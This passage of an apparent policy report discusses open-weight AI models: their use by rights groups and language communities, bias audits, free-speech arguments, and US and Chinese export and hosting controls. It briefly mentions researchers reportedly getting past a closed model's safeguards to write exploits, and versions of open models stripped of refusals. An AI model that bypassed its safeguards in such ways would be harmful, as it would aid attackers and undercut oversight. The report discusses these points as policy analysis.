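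The group needs the closed models only while it trains the program, which then runs on the group's own computers. This approach works if the group can safely send a sample to an outside company. It could do so here because California had already released the pages under its transparency laws. A group with secret witness statements would need an open model for the labeling too.

### When a service disappears

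The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a small American nonprofit, has begun moving its work away from large technology companies. HRDAG's *The Technology Freedom Cooperative Offers Civil Society New Independence from Big Tech* (2026) traces the decision to US sanctions against the International Criminal Court in February 2025. News agencies reported that Microsoft then closed the chief prosecutor's email account, which Microsoft disputes.

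HRDAG and four partner organizations now share servers that run only open-weight models. They can use the same model to repeat an analysis, whereas a closed developer might change or retire its model. They also keep copies of their files in several jurisdictions, including Canada, Mexico and Europe, so that no single government can destroy the evidence by seizing a server. The servers are already in use, but HRDAG has not published measured results from them. HRDAG also still partly depends on the companies it distrusts. The police records project relied on computing credits donated by Microsoft, according to HRDAG's *Millions of Pages of Police Use-of-Force Files Available through New Searchable Database*.

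A downloaded model is also useful where closed developers don't offer their services. OpenAI, for instance, doesn't make ChatGPT available in China, Russia or Iran. A downloaded model also keeps working when a government cuts off the internet, which the digital rights group Access Now counted 296 times in 2024. A field worker could still translate an interview or organize notes for a complaint, as long as the laptop has power. But without a connection, the worker couldn't use the model to send the complaint or get news from the next town.

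There is no well-documented case of activists relying on a language model during an internet shutdown. The Human Rights Foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) describes chatbots that run entirely on a phone as "pointing to a future" in which activists use their own devices. The foundation's own training program still depends on the cloud. It offers activists either leading closed models or models inside a "trusted execution environment", a protected part of a server meant to keep even the cloud operator from reading what users write.

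That is a sensible compromise for someone who can't afford the hardware. It usually requires open weights, because developers of closed models rarely give them to independent hosts. But it doesn't work offline, and researchers with physical access to servers have broken this kind of protection.

### What running a model at home costs

HRDAG says hosting its own models is expensive and maintaining the servers takes a lot of staff time. A large foundation paid for much of the hardware. Newsrooms and rights groups in poorer countries seldom have such a donor. They can run small models on a laptop, but would have to rent computing power for a large one like Kimi K3.

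Running a model locally also moves the risk of exposure to the user's own device. Police who seize an unlocked laptop get the original files and possibly a log of the questions its owner asked about them. From that log, they can learn which witnesses a lawyer considers important. Encrypting the disk helps unless the police can force the owner to unlock it.

Assistants that act for their users add another risk. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 6* warns that Clawdbot, an open-source assistant that can send emails and install software, could expose the entire computer if set up badly. An activist without technical help may be safer with a well-run hosted service than with a badly configured assistant at home. Which is safer depends on whether she has more to fear from her own government or from one that can give orders to the service.

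### Languages that companies neglect

When companies neglect a language because it has few paying customers, its speakers can fine-tune an open model on their own text or recordings. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, its open transcription model, Whisper, got most words wrong in Hausa and Yoruba, two of Nigeria's main languages. According to JournalismAI's *ICIR*, a Nigerian investigative newsroom chose Whisper as the base for a transcription tool suited to local speech, partly because the model was flexible. Journalists, fact-checkers and outside engineers built the tool.

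The benefits of fine-tuning are better documented for translation. In 2022 Masakhane, a network of African researchers, published a study of news translation in 16 African languages. It found that the most effective method was to fine-tune a large open model on a few thousand good translations, which a small team can produce. Training a model from scratch would take far more text than many of these languages have online.

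Switzerland took the more expensive route of training a model from scratch. Two universities and a national computing center built Apertus and released its weights, training data and code in September 2025. About 40 percent of the data is not in English, and it includes Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers. The developers reported that Apertus translated between German and Romansh better than a Llama model of the same size. But a wealthy government paid for this, so it is weak evidence of what a poor language community could do by itself.

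Some communities object to openness when it involves their own recordings. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built Māori speech recognition from recordings contributed by speakers and reported about 92 percent accuracy. It keeps control of the recordings so that outsiders can't profit from them without permission. Its staff criticized OpenAI for training Whisper on more than a thousand hours of Māori speech without asking. OpenAI then published Whisper's weights, which lets Māori speakers use the model for free but gives them no say in how others use it.

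### Testing models for discrimination

People can test a closed model by sending it questions, and many audits need nothing more. With the weights, they can also see the probability of every possible answer, examine the model's internal workings, and repeat the test years later on exactly the same version.

In a 2024 *Nature* study of dialect prejudice, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave five language models statements in African American English and in standard American English, then measured which traits, jobs and court verdicts the models associated with the speakers. In hypothetical criminal cases, the models convicted speakers of African American English 69 percent of the time and speakers of standard American English 62 percent. They chose a death sentence over life imprisonment 28 percent of the time for the first group and 23 percent for the second. Three of the models had open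 weights, but for GPT-4 the researchers had to change their method in some experiments because OpenAI's API didn't provide all the probabilities they needed.

With the weights, outsiders can also try to fix the problems they find in a model. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested how models screen job applicants. After they added realistic details about the employer, several models, both open and closed, favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. Telling the models not to discriminate didn't reliably help. The researchers could alter the internal workings of only the open models, where they located the signals that corresponded to race and sex and neutralized them. This usually reduced the gap to less than one percentage point.

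Such audits do less for someone who has lost a job or a benefit. That person may never learn which model the employer or agency used, and the employer or agency could have changed the model's behavior through instructions or further training. It is also hard to trace the source of a bias without the training data. Apertus is better in this respect because researchers can search its training text. So is OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI. The British civic charity mySociety uses OLMo 2, as it explains in *Running open LLM models* (2025).

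### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

Some advocates argue that publishing weights is free expression. Their main precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the 1990s the US government required a license to export encryption software, and its rules treated posting the code online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish a program he had written. In 1999, two of three judges on a federal appeals court panel ruled for him. They reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the rules let officials block publication in advance without firm deadlines or proper court review.

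By analogy, a scientist who publishes weights is sharing a result, and a license requirement would let an official decide whether others may see it. But *Bernstein* is well known but weak as precedent, because the full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the court never issued a new decision. Another appeals court did hold in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

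Weights also differ from source code, which people can read, because nobody can learn an idea by reading a list of trillions of numbers. The *Bernstein* panel limited its ruling to source code and left open whether it would protect the version that only a machine can read, which weights resemble more closely. Defenders can reply that researchers do learn from weights, as the work on hiring bias shows, even if they need software to do it, as scientists do to read a genome.

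Even if weights count as speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. A rule covering only models that had proved able to help build weapons could survive on similar reasoning, but a license requirement for every model would be much easier to challenge.

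Chinese developers generally can't claim First Amendment rights for what they publish in China, but Americans have a right to receive foreign publications. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. But in January 2025, the court upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership, mainly because the app could give China data on millions of Americans. That reasoning fits a Chinese company's hosted chatbot better than a downloaded model, which doesn't need to send anything to China.

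### The right to share in scientific progress

Another argument for open weights comes from the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The same article requires states to respect the freedom needed for research. In 2020 the UN committee that oversees the covenant called on states to promote open science and interpreted the right to include access to scientific knowledge as well as to finished products. Open weights fit that interpretation well, since a researcher in Nairobi can study and change the model instead of only buying answers from it.

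This doesn't amount to a right to download any particular model, especially not in the United States, which has not ratified the covenant. The covenant also protects authors' interests in their work and allows legal limits that promote the general welfare, and the committee recommends precaution when a technology might cause serious harm. A government could argue that cheap access to a hosted service is enough. The right has more force when a government, without showing that a model is dangerous, takes it away from people who already use it.

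### Do open weights spread power?

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* counts the "diffusion of power" among the main benefits of open weights, meaning that more people can build on AI, evaluate it and influence how others govern it. The Human Rights Foundation argues that activists can be sure of access to AI only if open-weight models become standard or are widely available on private cloud servers.

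Open weights free users from a company's control over access, but they have much less effect on who decides what to build. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that a few companies still control the computing power and the tools that most developers use. These companies also choose which parts of a model to publish, and can gain a reputation for openness while withholding what outsiders need to examine it properly.

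Abusers gain the same freedom from company control. Meduza's *The Russian counterterrorism unit behind Alexei Navalny's poisoning* (2026) reports that the unit tried to use Llama 2 to automate its search for dissent and that the project collapsed after a year and a half, but no license or company prevented the attempt.

The Human Rights Foundation argues that activists gain more from downloadable models than dictators do, because dictators already have investigators, designers and public relations firms, and dissidents usually don't. This is plausible for writing reports and searching documents, but less convincing for surveillance. A government that lacks the staff to read the messages it collects can use a model to search them, while dissidents have no comparable collection to search. Downloadable models can therefore make activists much more productive and still leave them in greater danger.

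The two sides also need different models. Most of the documented work by newsrooms and rights groups uses models small enough to run on a laptop or a modest server, so withholding one very large new model would harm them little at first. It could harm them more later, because developers often distill their best small models from large ones.

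## What governments can restrict, and what the restrictions cost

Governments can influence which models come next and who can run the largest ones, but they can't take back the small models that activists, police forces and criminals have already downloaded. They can act before a developer releases a model, when it publishes the weights, when websites distribute the file, when someone runs it, or when someone uses it for something illegal or risky. Acting early can keep a model from spreading, but only if the developer is under that government's jurisdiction. Restrictions at the later stages work against anyone in the country, whoever made the model, but they leave the file in circulation.

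### Testing and licensing before release

Governments can act before a model's weights are released, when there are no copies to recall. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn that current rules are poorly equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can bypass. A government could require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, including after deliberately fine-tuning them for harmful uses, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It could go further and require a license to publish the weights.

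A rule requiring tests before release might stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model by mistake, but it would not bind Moonshot in Beijing. Tests can also miss capabilities added by later training. A month of testing is a small burden for a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, but a heavy one for a university laboratory. Licensing is a heavier restriction because it lets an official decide what researchers may publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system.

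The US government does not require AI models to be tested or licensed. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary reviews of leading models before release and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). In August the White House settled on a framework for these reviews, under which companies can submit closed models. It does not plan to publish the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that nothing in the framework is supposed to restrict open models once developers have released them. That wording would still allow tests before release, but *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open-weight models are exempt from the guidelines.

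The exemption seems backwards. A check before release matters more for an open model because its developer can't switch it off if a problem appears later, as a closed developer can. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects a ban on open models but would make their developers reduce foreseeable risks. The reviews are voluntary, and delaying a model no better than Kimi K3 by a few weeks would do the United States very little harm. This weakens the best defense of the exemption, which is that reviews would slow American companies while Chinese ones ignored them.

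### Export law on published weights

Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. Posting a file online makes it available in every country, so that could also count as an export, but the export regulations generally exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain and pass on freely.

In January 2025 the Biden administration put some model weights under export control for the first time, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader rule on chips. The rule created a category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department exempted published weights because it judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed the risks. It also meant to exempt closed models less capable than the most capable open model.

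*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that these exclusions left most open-source AI outside the controls. The second exclusion would also have grown over time, since every strong Chinese release would have exempted more American closed models. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was also high. If training takes about six operations per parameter per token, a model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token would reach the threshold only after training on about 330 trillion tokens. A strong mixture-of-experts model like K3 could stay below it.

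The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026. An American company can therefore generally publish a model's weights without an export license.

A new control on publishing model weights couldn't target China without also affecting allies such as Canada, because a public download is open to everyone. Just Security points out that developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access, and that the control would do little about misuse within the United States. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that development could move to countries with looser rules, and that the US government would then know less about where models go. Another Just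 Security article predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would lead universities and start-ups in other countries to use Chinese models. Many already use them without any such restriction, so it is uncertain how many more would switch.

Restricting the release of weights would do the most for security if applied to an American model well ahead of the best Chinese ones. American companies currently keep those models closed, so for now a restriction would mostly matter if they later decided to release one.

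### The order that shut down two closed models

The government has used export law more aggressively against closed models than against open ones. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this was reportedly because an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write working exploits. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide.

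The department cited its power to control emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreigner in the world. Treating the use of a model over the internet as an export was also new. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

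The department and Anthropic negotiated an end to the restrictions after 18 days. Some partners, including organizations that run critical infrastructure, regained access to Mythos 5 early, on June 26. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

Politicians abroad reacted quickly. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models and said it was "never a good idea to have one option". *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) describes calls for European AI from politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, a centrist French presidential candidate, and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports similar alarm among US allies that had relied on American AI. The European Union had launched a "tech sovereignty" initiative earlier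 in June, so the order strengthened an existing movement.

Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* argues that Washington had "set fire to its own strategy" of getting the world to adopt American AI. In the August letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff, five senators noted that the share price of a Chinese laboratory under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the shutdown. Investors evidently expected the laboratory to gain customers, though the rise doesn't show that any customers switched.

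Outsiders can't judge whether the order prevented an attack, because the government has not published its evidence. Any protection was short-lived, since by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on three of UK AISI's simulated networks. American law let developers release entire models worldwide, even though the government had treated a Canadian's typed question to a closed model as an export.

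The Commerce Department might try to use a similar letter to stop an American company from publishing particular weights, since the exemption for published technology may not cover weights the company hasn't yet released. Nobody has tested this in court.

### Model libraries

The US government could order a site such as Hugging Face, which is based in New York, to take a model down. This would stop many casual users and make it harder to find versions that don't refuse requests. Determined users could still get the file from a Chinese model library, a file-sharing network or a friend.

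A model's large size does little to stop people from copying it. K3's file is about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive and takes about 31 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. The burden of takedowns falls mostly on lawful users. Researchers who want to study a removed model lose their easiest source, and a site that fears penalties may delete harmless adaptations along with dangerous ones. Takedowns work best against models with no good use, such as those that offenders have tuned to produce child abuse images.

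### Why hosting matters more for Kimi K3

K3 is much easier to download than to run. Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators, which draw as much power as dozens of homes. Police can't search every home for a laptop running an 8-billion-parameter model, but they have far fewer buildings to check for a cluster that large. Most such clusters belong to companies with paying customers and a business to lose. A hosting company can check who its customers are, look for signs of an attack and close accounts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on AI but argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse.

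States and rich criminals can avoid hosts by buying their own hardware, and others can use a host in a country with looser rules. Users can also run a very large model slowly from ordinary computer memory, as hobbyists did in early 2025 with DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At five tokens a second, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about seven minutes. Attacking a company network takes far more tokens. UK AISI allowed 100 million per attempt, which would take over seven months at that speed, or less if many of the tokens were input, because a computer can read text faster than it writes it. Controls on hosting therefore do more against long hacking runs than against someone who wants a few answers about a pathogen.

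Such controls do almost nothing about small models, except when users rent them for convenience, as Russia's APT28 did with Qwen. The controls also weaken over time because developers distill large models into smaller ones, so an ability that needs 64 accelerators this year may later need only a laptop.

Rules on hosting can reduce people's privacy. If a host has to inspect its customers' requests, it will also read a lawyer's witness statements. Sealed servers, which hide requests from the host, would protect the lawyer but also conceal hackers. One compromise is to check the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing power, without reading their requests. Most human rights groups would not be checked, since they use little computing power.

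*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate. Besides limiting what foreign data centers can sell to Chinese companies, the November 2026 rule requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the department thinks chips sent there are more likely to be diverted. Exporters can supply American companies in those countries without a license if they report the shipments, but they need one to supply a Brazilian university, even if it has no connection to China.

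### Procurement bans and criminal law

A government can easily decide what its own agencies use. A procurement ban keeps a suspect model away from sensitive files and from software that soldiers depend on, and officials can reverse it if tests turn out well. The public can still use the model, but agencies have fewer models to choose from. This matters most when no American open model is as good as the banned one. Hugging Face may have faced that lack of an equal American model after its break-in.

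The ban also needs a definition of a Chinese model, which is hard to write because some Emirati models are built on China's Qwen and some DeepSeek models are built on Meta's Llama. A rule based on the latest developer's nationality would miss some models derived from Chinese ones. A rule covering every descendant of a Chinese model would require vendors to trace each model's ancestry, which is often undisclosed.

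Governments can prosecute people who use any model to steal, threaten or publish fake intimate images. Prosecution burdens lawful users the least because it punishes misuse without restricting the model. But it usually comes after someone has been hurt, and the police have to identify the offender without a developer's logs. It is least effective against foreign spies and harms too large to repair, so governments look for ways to act earlier.

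### The argument over banning Chinese models

In the summer of 2026, Washington debated whether to restrict Chinese open models for everyone. Some administration officials suggested export controls and other measures to punish Chinese laboratories for allegedly distilling American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table," according to Lawfare.

Axios reports that in 2025 the administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department considered using its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and imposing restrictions based on supply-chain risk. Two other offices considered only advising against using Chinese models.

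In practice, the Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, although Axios describes it as a way to cut off American access. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet Hugging Face could still use its GLM-5.2 in July 2026. Making hosts liable would affect users more directly, at least for large models. Sanctions might prohibit payments to a Chinese developer, but the main US sanctions law exempts information and informational materials, so a free download could be hard to prohibit.

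Technology companies responded with July's open letter, arguing among other things that defenders need open models. OpenAI signed it, but The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Both companies face price competition from those models.

According to the same report, the White House preferred to ban specific models on security grounds. This is more defensible than a general ban because officials can act on evidence about each model. In July the evidence for banning K3 was weak, since it was much worse at hacking than the best American models. The case for banning K3.1 Pro would be stronger. But developers could evade a ban on a named model by releasing it again under another name, and attackers outside the United States could ignore the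 ban.

The debate over restrictions continued after the August framework. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, and that officials were still negotiating restrictions separately. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few companies controlling closed AI than of Chinese competition. On November 4, Jennifer Tridgell and her co-authors were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The major restriction introduced that month applied to chips.

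### China's draft controls

The Chinese government may limit the spread of Chinese models before the US government does. After Xi Jinping's speech in July 2026, Tech Policy Press warned against treating his support for open source as the whole of China's policy. On October 16, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission.

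China's proposed export-control catalogue would ban exports of AI agents that serve national defense, critical information infrastructure or core government work, and of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The catalogue would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

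For ordinary models, the treatment depends on how people abroad get access:

| Form of access | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Paid or free use through an API, website or app | Not covered |
| Weights and papers already public | Exempt |
| New open-source releases | Automatic or simplified licensing |
| Deployment abroad of a model containing restricted technology | Covered |

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) and Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) report the commerce ministry's explanation, which describes the exemptions. The ministry says that it wants to prevent misuse and that the catalogue doesn't target any country.

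China would supervise the transfer of weights and leave online access alone. The United States did nearly the opposite in June, when it restricted online access to two closed models but not published weights. China's approach has commercial and political advantages for China, because foreigners who use a Chinese company's website pay the company, send it their data and can be cut off later.

The draft catalogue has not stopped open releases. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 within days of the draft, and Moonshot published those of K3.1 Pro in November. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by October 22. The ministries took comments until November 15 and appear not to have issued a final version, but companies have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement.

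Even if the Chinese government grants licenses automatically, it can later stop doing so. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing can cut off the supply of open weights when it chooses. The clauses on hacking could matter first. If officials applied them to general models, developers might need permission to release the next model as capable as K3.1 Pro outside China. That would help protect American hospitals from criminals, but it would also leave the rights groups and ministries that depend on Chinese weights with aging models, a concern for the countries discussed in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*.

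### Losing sight of users or gaining time

Opponents argue that restrictions drive users to places where nobody can watch them. This argument is weak for small models, which users can already run in private, but stronger for K3. If Washington barred American companies from hosting K3, a start-up could turn to Moonshot's own service. That would give a Chinese company data that had stayed in the United States, and make the start-up more visible to Beijing. A criminal could turn to a host abroad that doesn't answer American subpoenas, which would make his activity harder for the FBI to see.

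Supporters of restrictions reply that delay gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose an American model is five months ahead of the best Chinese one. Keeping its weights private for those five months prevents some attacks, even if defenders do nothing. If defenders also get early access to the model, they can find flaws and distribute repairs, many of which take weeks. But five months is too short for a hospital to replace old equipment or a country to build up its defenses against new diseases.

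The two arguments apply to different models, so they conflict less than the debate suggests. Delay can work only while a model's weights are private and no rival has published an equally capable model. Once K3 was available everywhere, restricting it could no longer achieve that delay, but could still make the government lose sight of the people using K3 on American servers.
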